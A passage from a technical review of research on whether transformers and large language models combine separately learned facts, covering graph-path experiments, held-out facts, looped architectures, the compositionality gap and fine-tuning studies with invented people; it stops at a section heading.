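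Trained models do make such errors. In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (2026), transformers trained on paths through a graph began to invent direct edges between nodes several steps apart, and their accuracy fell as training continued. When Ravfogel and colleagues made the embeddings too small, 78% to 84% of the mistakes were correct answers for the same subject under a different relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. The share was much lower with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy (39% against 84% in one comparison).

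*Generalization or Hallucination?* tested false links in five pretrained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers paired facts about fictitious people arbitrarily, for example each sport with a kind of music. The training data stated every person's sport, but the kind of music for only 20% of the people. For the others, the researchers ranked ten candidate answers by probability, with the most probable at 0. A model that could only distinguish the five kinds of music from the other candidates would rank the matching one at 2.0 on average. The models did better than this in 17 of 20 tests with arbitrary or deliberately wrong pairings. They did best with real associations between cities and languages, where the average rank was at most 0.13. The training data supported the arbitrary inferences as consistently as the real ones, so whether the arbitrary ones are mistakes depends on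 what is true in the world.

### Distant pairs can be easier

Rankings can be used to test whether a model compares items using a learned map or step-by-step inference. Suppose a model learns that A ranks above B, B above C, and so on, and must then compare two items that never appeared together. If it has placed each item on a line with some random error, distant items are easier to tell apart. When the standard deviation of that error equals the gap between neighbours, the model gets 76% of adjacent pairs right and 99.8% of pairs four places apart. If it instead chains the stated comparisons, and each step is 95% reliable, accuracy falls from 95% for adjacent pairs to 81% for pairs four places apart.

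Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, found both patterns. Small transformers and 40 human participants did better on distant pairs when they had learned a ranking of seven items beforehand, and worse on distant pairs when the comparisons were new and shown to them at the time. In 15 of 18 large language models, accuracy rose with distance for familiar rankings, such as countries by population, and fell with distance for invented rankings given in the prompt. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) also compares relations learned in the weights with relations given in the prompt, using small transformers, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues cite its results as support for their own.

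This extends the evidence beyond invented tokens, but the test with large models has a weakness. Pretraining text includes countries' populations, so a model can compare two stored numbers without inferring anything from comparisons between neighbours. Unlike most facts, a ranking also fits on a single line. Distance helps only with questions about order. For questions about connection, like the one about France and Western Europe, the score on the map falls as the path gets longer, much as it does in path aggregation.

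### Two opposite results about joining paths

The reachability theorem in ALPINE and the path-star experiment seem to conflict. In ALPINE's simplified network, the reachability table has no information about a leaf that never appears as a target, so the network could only choose an arm at random. But in the path-star experiment, Noroozizadeh and colleagues' transformers chose the correct arm up to 100% of the time.

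The theorem itself is easy to reconcile with this, because its one coordinate per node rules out any geometry. But Wang and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers, with learnable embeddings, and those still struggled to join paths, so the difference must also lie in the tasks, the data or the models:

| | ALPINE | Path-star |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | paths labelled with source and target | single edges, plus paths for 75% of leaves |
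| Direction of edges | forward only | both directions |
| Choices along a path | possibly one at every node | one, at the root |
| Largest transformer | 6 layers, 120 dimensions | 12 layers, 784 dimensions |

Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that ALPINE's models failed because they never memorised edges separately, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Zhong and colleagues' models trained on every edge and still failed on most degree-3 pairs. Edge direction is a better candidate, because the path-star models also failed without reversed edges. The shape of the graph matters as well. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues added a branch at every node, accuracy remained above chance but was much lower when the test paths lay in parts of the graph with no training paths.

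A map could help in the earlier example, which has the training paths a–b–c and c–d–e and the edge a–x. Without directions, these edges form the chain x–a–b–c–d–e. Multiplying each node's Fiedler value by e's gives −0.25 for b and −0.93 for x, so a model with this geometry would correctly prefer b as the first step from a to e. Observed reachability gives b and x the same score.

Suppose the graph also has a node y, with edges to it from a and e. If edge directions are ignored, y is next to e and looks like an even better step than b, but no path leads from y to e. If transformers trained on a directed graph use this kind of map, they should often step to nodes like y, which lie close to the target but beyond it. A model limited to observed reachability should not favor these nodes.

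## Composing facts about entities never seen in a composition

The path-aggregation formula gives a rule the same weight for every entity, so a model that behaves like the formula should combine facts about one person as easily as facts about another. Researchers can test this by training a model on single facts about everyone but combined facts about only some people. If the model then correctly answers two-hop questions about the others, it has learned a rule that applies to new cases rather than a list of answers.

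### Why the second fact needs another copy

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Boshi Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) introduced an experiment that most later studies have adapted. (Xinyi Wang led the path-aggregation work.) The experiment uses a random graph of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. The training data contained all 40,000 facts individually, plus two-hop questions built from 95% of them. The other 5% never appeared in a composed example. This split holds out facts, not entities, because an entity with one held-out fact usually has about 19 others that appear in compositions.

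An eight-layer GPT-2 trained on 7.2 two-hop examples for each composed fact fitted its training data in about 14,000 steps. By then, its accuracy on new questions about the composed facts had not exceeded 9.2%, but after roughly 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all of them correctly. Improvement this long after a model has fitted its training data is called grokking. Accuracy on questions that joined two held-out facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

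The explanation lies in the order of the layers. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "the spouse of the performer of Imagine". The lower layers find the performer, John Lennon, and the upper layers then look up his spouse. The upper layers therefore need their own copy of the fact that Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono, which is consistent with Johnston and colleagues' inference from storage capacity that such facts are stored twice. Boshi Wang and colleagues found this split between lower and upper layers by reading the model's internal states and swapping states between questions. In their eight-layer model, the bridge entity (the answer to the first step) was in place by layer 5. Training rewards a second copy only for facts that serve as the second step of some training question, so the upper layers never store facts held out of that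 role.

The same explanation accounts for the long delay before the improvement. A model that memorises every training example has to store about 314,000 items, while one that keeps two copies of the composed facts needs at most 78,000. Memorising is quicker to learn, but weight decay eventually favours the smaller solution. Consistent with this, stronger weight decay made the improvement come sooner.

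Comparisons are a good test of this account, because a model deciding which of two people is older can look up both ages at once, in the same layers, and needs no second copy of the facts. The same kind of transformer learned to compare held-out facts correctly. In another test, Boshi Wang and colleagues made the upper four layers share weights with the lower four, so that one copy could serve both steps. The model then began to combine held-out facts too, though this took much longer than with facts it had seen in compositions.

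### Unseen first steps and unseen second steps

A question can also combine one held-out fact with one composed fact. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that after long training, their models could use a held-out fact as the first step but never as the second. When the researchers excluded certain facts from the second step during training, the model failed on questions that needed them there, even though it had been trained on the same facts as first steps.

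The first step is easier because a transformer's internal state at the word "performer" depends only on the words so far. The state is therefore the same whether the text goes on to name Lennon or to ask about his spouse, so training on the single fact shapes the same state that the two-hop question uses. Ye and colleagues found that states for the same bridge entity came to point in similar directions, first for composed facts and later for held-out ones, and accuracy rose along with this alignment. This success appeared when 80% of the facts were available for composition, but not when 50% or 30% were.

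Being able to decode the bridge entity from the model's state did not predict success. Early in training, when the model could do little more than repeat its training examples, the right bridge was already decodable for 92% of composed facts.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, examined what the upper layers learn from single facts. When a prompt asks directly for Lennon's spouse, the lower layers compute the answer by layer 5, and a simple linear map converts the state there almost exactly into the final output. The upper layers only pass the answer on, so learning the single fact does not train them to retrieve an answer, as a two-hop question requires. The researchers then trained only the upper layers on the held-out facts, using internal states instead of words as input. Accuracy on the previously failing questions rose substantially, although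 this training contained no two-hop questions.

An ordinary transformer can get similar practice from its training text. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, repeated each individual fact with a meaningless token in front, which moved the entity and relation to the positions they affect in the second step of a two-hop question. On a graph of 200 entities, a GPT-2-like model then learned to combine held-out facts with 100% accuracy. The change failed when only the held-out facts had the new format or when training included no two-hop examples. On the original graph of 2,000 entities, accuracy rose but had not reached 100% when training ended.

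The reason this works is less clear. The lower layers could look up a shifted fact just as they look up an ordinary one, so the upper layers don't have to store it. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the composed facts link the new format to the two-hop questions. The model may answer shifted versions of the composed facts with the copies already in its upper layers, and then store the shifted held-out facts there too. Whatever the reason, the failure isn't a fixed limit of the architecture.

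### Fifty thousand people without composed text

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, held out entities and used English sentences instead of bare symbols. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer, a city of work, one friend and one enemy. Half of the people could appear in composed text, while the rest appeared only in ordinary biographies. Friends and enemies always came from the same half, so no held-out person appeared in a composed example in any role.

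The researchers trained GPT-2 models from scratch on five paraphrased biographies of each person, mixed with one of nine kinds of added text. Some added text omits the bridge entity, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford", and some names it, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford". Other versions present the same facts as structured records. They then fine-tuned each model on questions about three quarters of the exposed people and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the held-out half. The table shows the share of two-hop questions that the 124-million-parameter model answered exactly.

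| Added text | Exposed people | Held-out people |
|---|---|---|
| Records of single facts | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sentences that omit the bridge | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Sentences that name the bridge | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Records that omit the bridge | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Records that name the bridge | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Both kinds of record | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Both kinds of sentence | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Both kinds of sentence and record | 0.76 | 0.01 |
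| All formats | 0.71 | 0.01 |

A model with Llama's architecture gave much the same results. With some formats, the models forgot many of the single facts about held-out people. But even on questions where a model could supply both single facts, its two-hop accuracy for these people was 0.00 in all nine conditions, so forgetting alone does not explain the failures.

The failure for held-out people is clear, but the success for exposed people may not come from composition. Karmim and colleagues call the test questions unseen because fine-tuning left them out. They don't say that pretraining left out the answers, and the composed text drew on all the exposed people. The sentences that omit the bridge added about 70 million distinct tokens, or 87 for each of the 800,000 possible two-hop facts about these people, which is enough to state every fact several times. The model could therefore have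 read where Marcus Halloway's friend was born and recalled the answer without knowing who the friend is.

Other figures in the paper support the same conclusion. In the best condition, the model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions overall but only 60% of those for which it could supply both single facts. A model that combined the facts should do better when it has both. The same pattern appears in all six conditions with substantial accuracy, although the two sets of figures may come from different runs. Three-hop accuracy never rose above 2%, even for exposed people, so what the models learned from two-hop text did not extend to three-hop questions.

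The sentences that name the bridge resemble the random walks in the path-aggregation study, because each contains a complete path. They did not help at all with two-hop questions, even about the people they described. Once the text has named Delia Crane, the model needs only one fact about her to predict "Ashford" and does not have to identify her itself.

### Does the shared-entity objection apply to the random-walk study?

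Karmim and colleagues criticize the 2024 random-walk experiments for not strictly separating training entities from test entities. The criticism is correct, so those experiments can't show that a model applies a rule to entities it has never seen in a path.

The random-walk study tested whether a model could restore missing edges, not whether it could answer two-hop questions. A model can infer France's region only if it has learned something about France. Sharing entities between training and test would be a flaw if it gave away the answer, but the training text did not contain the missing triple. It contained the facts needed to infer it.

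The criticism limits what the results mean, because accuracy on missing edges could come from a general rule or from separate knowledge of each country built up from many walks through it. A fairer comparison would train the model on only isolated triples about some countries and on walks through the others, then test it on missing edges in both groups.

### Running the same layers twice

If the obstacle is that later layers lack the facts, a model could reuse the same layers. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, passes its output back through the same stack of layers, so it needs to store each fact only once.

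Kohli and colleagues tested this on the graph of 2,000 entities with 5% of the facts held out. A four-layer model that ran its layers once failed completely on questions that joined held-out facts, as did an ordinary eight-layer model. The four-layer model succeeded when it ran its layers twice, and learned faster when it ran them four times (about 2,000 passes through the data instead of 7,000). It first memorised its examples, then learned to combine facts it had seen composed, and only much later learned to combine the held-out facts.

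Looped models could also handle longer chains than those they were trained on. On a smaller graph, a model trained with eight loops on questions of up to 12 hops could answer questions of up to 19 hops when it ran more loops at test time, although too many loops made the answers worse. The facts in these questions had appeared in training compositions, so the result shows that the procedure extends to longer questions but not that it extends to new entities.

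*DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) made the test harder by using two graphs with the same 50 relations but no entities in common. Each graph has 500 entities, 5,000 facts and 50,000 possible two-hop questions. Training covered all the single facts of both graphs and 10,000 two-hop questions from the first graph. A plain looped model correctly answered 71.1% of new two-hop questions about the first graph and 8.3% about the second.

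After the first loop, the model gave the right bridge entity a probability of almost exactly 1 on both graphs. But its internal state was very different from the embedding it uses for the entity's name (cosine similarity of only about 0.3), so the second loop in effect received Lennon in an unfamiliar form. When Fu and colleagues mixed the state in equal parts with the embedding of the most probable entity, accuracy approached 100% on both graphs without any retraining. Their DiscoLoop architecture builds this in by adding the embedding of the model's current prediction to its state between loops, at every position.

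Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, got a different result with the same design. They wrote the facts of two such graphs as short sentences, like "a 's r is b" for a single fact. None of the models they tested (an ordinary eight-layer transformer, a plain looped one and DiscoLoop) answered more than 1.2% of questions about the held-out graph. DiscoLoop failed in all 32 runs, including some in its original format. They found that the model worked out or memorised an answer in the first loop, then copied it in the second without using the bridge. When they stopped the model from feeding its prediction back at the answer position, two runs in the original format reached 97% and 100%. The DiscoLoop paper doesn't give the model size or training settings for this task, so the reason for the disagreement is unknown.

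Zhang and Chen's own looped models, called Baton, keep the prediction in a separate slot that the answer position can't use to copy its own first answer. In the version they study most, Baton-Q₀, an extra computation predicts at each position what would come next if the next word were "is". After "a 's r₁", this prediction is the bridge. The model writes the bridge's embedding into the slot, and the second loop reads it there. When trained on answers alone, Baton-Q₀ and a simpler version, Baton-H, reached 98% to 100% on the held-out graph and stayed near that level. A third version, which could copy answers to single facts, rose to about 85% and then fell.

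To check that the form of the bridge matters, Zhang and Chen replaced the bridge's embedding with the raw internal state. The model still identified the right bridge for at least 99.9% of questions about the held-out graph, but it answered almost none of them correctly. It answered more than 90% of new questions about the other graph correctly.

Baton therefore shows that a reusable form of composition is possible, but not that a standard model would learn one, since the design relies on "is" coming before every answer in this small language.

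The plain looped models did much better in Kohli and colleagues' experiment than in these two, possibly for two reasons. Kohli and colleagues trained on about seven two-hop examples per fact, compared with two here, and the entities in their held-out facts also appeared in compositions. When Zhang and Chen doubled the number of two-hop examples, the plain looped model answered every kind of question about the first graph but still at most 7.2% of those about the second. No experiment has yet used seven two-hop examples per fact while keeping the entities in the held-out facts out of the training compositions.

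### What changes when the model must predict every token

All the successes with held-out facts so far came from models trained to predict only the answer. Pretraining penalises errors on every token, including many that the preceding text doesn't determine. After "a 's r₁ 's", the next token could be any relation of the bridge entity, just as a random walk that has reached Lennon could follow any of his edges.

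Under this full next-token loss, Baton-H never learned to answer questions about the held-out graph. The position that should identify the bridge has to predict the next relation instead. Baton-Q₀ finds the bridge in a separate computation with no target of its own. Its accuracy rose to an average peak of 78%, then fell to an average of 49% by the end of training, with individual runs ranging from 14% to 86%.

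Memorisation is one possible explanation. Each entity in these graphs has ten relations, but on average only about two of them follow any given description in the training sentences. If exactly two do, once each, a model that has memorised them gives each a probability of 1/2, while one that treats all ten alike gives each 1/10. Memorising lowers the loss by ln 5 ≈ 1.61 per sentence. Averaged over descriptions with different numbers of continuations, the reduction is 1.37, and a calculation from the sampling procedure gives the same figure. Other undetermined tokens bring the total to 2.03 per two-hop sentence. These reductions depend on which sentences are in the sample, and do not show whether the model has learned the facts.

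To measure the effect, Zhang and Chen split the gradient into three terms. Let q be the model's probabilities for the next token, p_train the frequencies in the training data, and p_ref a reference that treats all entities alike. If e_y is a list of zeros with a 1 for the token that actually came next, the gradient with respect to the model's scores is

$$q-e_y=(q-p_{\text{ref}})+(p_{\text{ref}}-p_{\text{train}})+(p_{\text{train}}-e_y)$$

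The middle terms cancel, so the split is correct. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the first bracket pulls the model towards the reference and the second towards the training frequencies. The last is sampling noise, which averages to zero over the training data. For the description with two continuations, take a model that already gives each of the ten relations a probability of 1/10:

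| Relation | Whole gradient | Towards reference | Towards frequencies | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one that comes next | −0.9 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| The other one in the data | +0.1 | 0 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| Each of the remaining eight | +0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | 0 |

A negative entry raises a relation's score. This model already matches the reference, but training keeps pushing it towards the two relations in its sample.

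The algebra would hold for any choice of reference, so it can't show by itself what causes the decline. Zhang and Chen therefore removed the terms by changing the training targets. Training the model to match the training frequencies instead of the observed token removes the noise. Training it to match the reference also removes the pull towards the frequencies. The table gives Baton-Q₀'s average accuracy on the held-out graph over six runs.

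| Targets at undetermined positions | Peak | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Observed tokens | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Training frequencies | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Reference probabilities | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| None (answers only) | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Removing the noise helped, but removing the reward for memorised frequencies brought no further gain, and accuracy still declined. So although the loss rewards copying the training frequencies, that reward can't fully explain the decline. The differences between rows can't be added up as separate contributions, because each change of target alters the whole course of training.

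The target for the second relation mattered most. Dropping it while using reference probabilities everywhere else kept accuracy at 99%, and adding only this target to answer-only training lowered final accuracy to 37%. Having to predict a relation of the bridge right after its description therefore lowers accuracy, even when the target favours none of the relations. With observed tokens as targets, accuracy ended at only 61% even after this target was dropped.

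During the decline, the models could still recall every fact about the held-out graph and usually still found the right bridge, but they failed in the second step. Writing the true bridge into the slot raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points. Zhang and Chen do not establish how the extra targets disrupt this step, and no single change to the optimiser's settings prevented the decline.

These results don't transfer directly to random-walk text. In both kinds of text, the choice of the next relation is undetermined, but a random walk names each entity before that choice, whereas these two-hop sentences describe the entity without naming it. The models also had only 3.4 million parameters and were trained on every sentence 3,000 times. A large language model is trained on most of its text far fewer times, so it may never reach the stage where the decline begins.

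### How the graph models fare

Each entity in these graphs has only one tail per relation. Under the path ranking algorithm's step probability, the correct answer to a two-hop question therefore has a path probability of 1, whether or not the entities have appeared in compositions. The path sum thus predicts equal accuracy on these questions for exposed and held-out entities, but the accuracy of ordinary transformers clearly differs between the two.

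For two-hop questions, seeing a path written out is neither enough nor always necessary for a model to succeed. Xinyi Wang and colleagues' extra assumption, that a model can only aggregate paths it has seen written out, would explain the failure on held-out people. But Karmim and colleagues' sentences that name the bridge do write out the paths, and accuracy was still 0.02. Baton and the model trained on shifted facts succeeded without seeing the relevant paths.

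Observed reachability, a table that never joins separate training sequences, correctly predicts that ordinary models can't combine held-out facts. But it wrongly predicts that they also fail on new combinations of facts that appeared in other compositions, when ordinary transformers eventually get nearly all of these right. The theorem's one-layer network has no later layer in which to look up a second fact.

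Coverage comes closest to explaining the results for ordinary transformers. In Boshi Wang and colleagues' experiments, the number of two-hop examples per fact determined how soon a model generalised, while the number of entities made no difference. With 7.2 examples per fact and about 19 usable relations per entity, two descriptions of the same bridge entity share about 7.2²/19 ≈ 2.7 contexts, however many entities there are. The tables in the coverage experiments behaved differently because their number of facts grew with the square of the number of tokens.

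The account can also explain the asymmetry between the two steps if we count a single fact as one more shared context. "The performer of Imagine" and "the singer of Jealous Guy" each lead to John Lennon on their own, so a model can swap them in longer questions. The account therefore predicts that a model will succeed with a held-out first step, but will fail if the training data leave out the single facts about the composed descriptions, because the two kinds of description then share no context. When Ye and colleagues trained a model without those single facts, it failed as predicted.

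For a held-out second step, the model would have to replace "the performer of Imagine" with "John Lennon". When only facts are held out, the data support this swap because the description and the name lead to the same answers, such as a birthplace. Ordinary transformers still don't make the swap, though looped ones can. When whole entities are held out, the data contain no shared context that would justify the swap. Baton succeeds anyway because it reuses one computation for both steps, which Chang and colleagues treat as a separate way of generalising. Coverage is therefore a better description of what ordinary transformers tend to learn from such data than of what a network can learn.

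None of these experiments tests the path sum on its original task, predicting missing triples. Researchers could build two separate graphs that obey the same rules, include the implied facts in the training data for one but not the other, and then test whether the model can fill them in. If the rule weights are shared across entities, the model should restore missing facts about as well in the second graph as in the first.

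## Two-hop questions put to large pretrained models

Large pretrained models learn from trillions of tokens of ordinary text, which states some facts thousands of times and answers many two-hop questions directly. If the models can aggregate only paths stated in a single training document, as Xinyi Wang and colleagues assumed, they should fail whenever the two facts appear only in separate documents. They often do, with clear exceptions, and the newest models perform much better than those of 2024.

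### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues named the problem in 2022. They asked models of the GPT-3 family two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects, and the models often answered wrongly even when they knew both facts. The compositionality gap is the share of such failures:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{\text{both single facts right, combined answer wrong}}{\text{both single facts right}}$$

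Larger GPT-3 models answered more single-fact questions correctly, but their gap was no smaller. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) also found the gap in newer models, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2, on a wider range of tasks. Some tasks use facts, such as going from a book to its author's birth year, and others use words, such as finding an antonym and translating it into Spanish. As worded, the study's definition of the gap divides by all examples, so figures from different studies may not be comparable. For example, if a model answers both single-fact questions correctly in half of the examples but gets the combined question wrong in half of those, the gap is 50% by the formula above and 25% by this definition.

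In 2024, two groups looked for the intermediate step inside the models. Sohee Yang and colleagues used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They found good evidence that models internally recalled the singer, Stevie Wonder, but weaker evidence that they then used this to find his mother. The results varied greatly with the type of question. According to a summary by Balesni and colleagues, Eden Biran and colleagues found that models often identified the bridge entity but the later layers did not use it.

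Balesni and colleagues later tested 19 models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Qwen families on Biran and colleagues' questions. They used 1,500 questions for each model and scored only those whose single facts the model could recall. They also dropped questions that a model could answer with the starting entity or the first relation left out. Many of the models still scored zero in most categories when they had to answer immediately, though the gap seemed to narrow as models got larger.

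### Longer chains and newer models

Accuracy falls steeply as chains get longer. The three large open models in ImplicitHop answered 37% to 64% of two-fact questions from memory. For chains of four or more facts, Detkov and colleagues measured at most 12%, even though the models knew every fact. A four-fact chain has three joins, so if each join succeeded independently with probability 0.64, the whole chain would succeed 26% of the time. At least for the best model, long chains are therefore harder than a series of separate two-fact questions.

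When the prompt stated the facts with invented names, accuracy was at least 94% with up to three facts. With six facts, it fell to 29% for Kimi and to chance for the other two models. With real names, six-fact accuracy rose to between 36% and 71%, presumably because the models could then use both the prompt and their memory.

Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* used questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Some prompts also contained filler, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question:

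| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. The filler contains no information about the answer, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute, though not more layers. Repeating the question helped about as much as adding filler. There is a small risk that the Gemini figures are wrong, because Greenblatt could not turn off the model's written reasoning. Greenblatt counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but the service might have hidden some reasoning.

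A related test compares questions whose facts a model can recall in parallel with questions whose facts it must recall in sequence. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly added two recalled numbers, such as an age at death and the number of plays Shakespeare wrote, in 85.7% of cases. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, its accuracy fell to 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. In small transformers, Boshi Wang and colleagues found the same contrast between comparing facts and chaining them.

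The most recent model tested in this way is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without*, compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 newly written prompts. Four of them end in the same steps. They ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one whose name a capital city's airport bears. The prompts differ only in how they identify the city:

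| Description of the city | Astra | Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The series is a clean test of chain length because each prompt adds one step to the last and the answer stays the same. But it covers only one chain, and repeated runs show how reliably the model answers a particular question, not how many such questions it can answer. With 50 runs each, the difference between 70% and 62% could be chance. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol.

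Subramani suspects that Astra's looped architecture caused the improvement, which would fit Kohli and colleagues' results with small looped models. But OpenAI attributes it to a more capable model, not to recurrence. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports that reasoning without written steps improves both with some architectural changes and with lower perplexity, a measure that falls as next-token loss falls. Both explanations therefore remain possible for Astra, and comparing looped and ordinary models with the same training data and loss would help decide between them.

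### Removing a shortcut also removes the path

A model may answer a question about real people correctly because the answer appears on some web page. The 2024 study that described the relation–object and subject–object shortcuts, also by Sohee Yang and colleagues, therefore excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training text. Among the remaining questions for which a model knew both underlying facts, the best models answered about 80% correctly when the bridge entity was a country and about 5% when it was a year.

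This filter also happens to test the assumption about written-out paths. Any document that contains a complete path from head to answer contains both ends, so the filter removes complete paths along with shortcuts. If the filter works as intended, a model that can only aggregate paths it has seen written out should fail on all the remaining questions. The result for years is close to that prediction, but the one for countries contradicts it.

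The path sum doesn't explain the difference between countries and years either. Both kinds of entity have very many edges, so a walk that can follow any of them gives both a low path probability. A walk restricted to the relations in the question reaches the right answer with probability 1 in both cases, if each relation has only one tail.

Coverage is a plausible explanation. Writers often refer to a country indirectly, for example as the place where someone was born, and then mention its language, capital or government. Different descriptions of one country therefore share many contexts. Writers have much less reason to say who won a prize in the year an unrelated person was born, so different descriptions of a year share few contexts. No one has tested this explanation by counting such contexts in a training corpus.

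The low figure for years also dates from 2024. Most of Greenblatt's questions use a number or a year as the bridge, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop ones correctly. Greenblatt chose facts that are unlikely to appear together, and designed each type of question so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The two sets of questions differ too much for a comparison to show how much models have improved, but recent models can evidently use numbers and years as bridges.

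Performance may also depend on how well known the facts are. On a subset of two-hop questions about facts that Greenblatt considered more prominent, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, although Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

### Invented facts in separate and shared documents

Balesni and colleagues invented 693 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a birthplace, such as Russ, Hay and the city of Showing. They fine-tuned four pretrained models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) on 30 paraphrases of each question about a single fact. For 450 chains, the training data also contained the two-hop question, both with and without written steps. They then tested the models on two-hop questions about the other 243 chains, whose entities never appeared in a two-hop training example.

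All four models recalled the single facts and could usually combine them in writing, but their accuracy was at chance when they had to answer immediately. Throughout training, the two open models had almost the same loss on the correct answers as on those answers shuffled among the questions, so they had not learned even a weak preference for the right city.

| How the model received the two facts | Two-hop accuracy without written steps |
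|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | above chance |
| The same, separated by facts about three other couples | lower, but above chance |
| The same, separated by facts about ten other couples | chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt among ten other chains | above chance |
| First invented, second known from pretraining | about 20% |

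Two attempts to get the model to combine facts from separate documents failed. In the first, the researchers trained Llama's lower layers on the first facts and higher layers on the second, so that the model stored them in the order it would need them. If facts were stored in random layers, about half the pairs would already be in the right order, so order alone could not explain a complete failure. In the second, they added a penalty that pushed the model's state at layer 10 of 32 towards the bridge entity. The model learned to produce the right bridges for the training questions but not for the test questions, so this attempt doesn't show whether a correct bridge would have been enough.

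Of all the experiments on pretrained models, the same-document case comes closest to the random-walk account. "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing" is a two-step walk in ordinary English, while the separate-document version contains the same facts without joining them in a path. The comparison resembles the shuffling control that the 2024 walk experiments lacked, and it shows that the arrangement of facts matters for large pretrained models too, at least during fine-tuning.

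But the model can succeed here without combining the two facts. When the training text reaches "Showing", both Russ and Hay are already in the context, so an update can link either of them to the city. Balesni and colleagues suggest that Russ becomes directly predictive of Showing when the facts share a document, but predicts only Hay when they are in separate documents. A model with that direct link could answer the two-hop question without recalling Hay. The fine-tuning documents can therefore create a subject–object shortcut even though invented names rule out answers from pretraining.

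The results with intervening text don't show whether the model aggregates paths or only associates names with cities. Accuracy hardly changed when the extra sentences described Russ and Hay, such as their heights and hobbies, but it fell when they described other couples. With ten other couples, accuracy was at chance, though the loss remained slightly better than chance. A system that aggregates paths might fail to pick out the relevant path among so many unrelated facts. A system that only associates names with cities would also do worse, because each document would mention Russ with eleven cities instead of one.

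A better test would change Hay's birthplace afterwards, in documents that don't mention Russ. A model that combines the facts should then give the new city as the birthplace of Russ's spouse, while one that has linked Russ directly to Showing should still give the old one.

### One invented fact and one natural fact

The strongest evidence of implicit reasoning comes from the mixed case, where the model learns one fact in fine-tuning and the other in pretraining. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on invented facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked about real properties of the language, such as its creator or release year. They built 17 datasets of this kind, each with about 20 invented facts. The fine-tuning data contained no two-hop questions.

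The model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the natural ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. If it succeeded only when it could recall both facts, it combined them in roughly 0.20 / (0.99 × 0.65) ≈ 31% of those cases. This is an average over 63 question types, and the results varied widely between types.

Guessing popular answers could explain some of the accuracy, but not the loss. A model that ignored the person's name would have the same average loss on the correct answers as on the shuffled ones, because both sets contain the same answers. The actual loss was much lower on the correct answers. Since Nadia is fictional, no document could have connected her to Scala's creator, so the model must have combined facts from separate documents.

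Observed reachability and the assumption about written-out paths both predict failure here, so this result counts against both as accounts of large models. Balesni and colleagues call the contrast with fully invented facts surprising and leave it unexplained. Work on small transformers by Zhang and colleagues and by others suggests an explanation. If a fact had never appeared in a composition, those models could use it as the first step but not as the second. Pretraining text may well have combined the fact that Martin Odersky created Scala with many other facts, but it can't have done so with Hay's birthplace.

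If this is right, Balesni and colleagues' conclusion is too broad. They state that models can combine two separately learned facts as long as one of them is natural, but the natural fact came second in all 17 datasets. Researchers could test the reverse order by teaching a model an invented fact about John Lennon, such as his favourite bird, and then asking for the favourite bird of the performer of "Imagine". The explanation from small models predicts that an ordinary transformer will usually fail, even though it learned during pretraining who performed "Imagine".

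Scala also has far more facts attached to it than Hay does. Each invented bridge entity appeared in just two single facts and at most one two-hop question. Since more compositions per fact sped up learning in small transformers, the invented data may have included too few facts and questions about each entity. Adding more of both for each invented spouse would show whether the difficulty comes from fine-tuning itself or from the small number of connections.

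### Reading the steps from the model's layers

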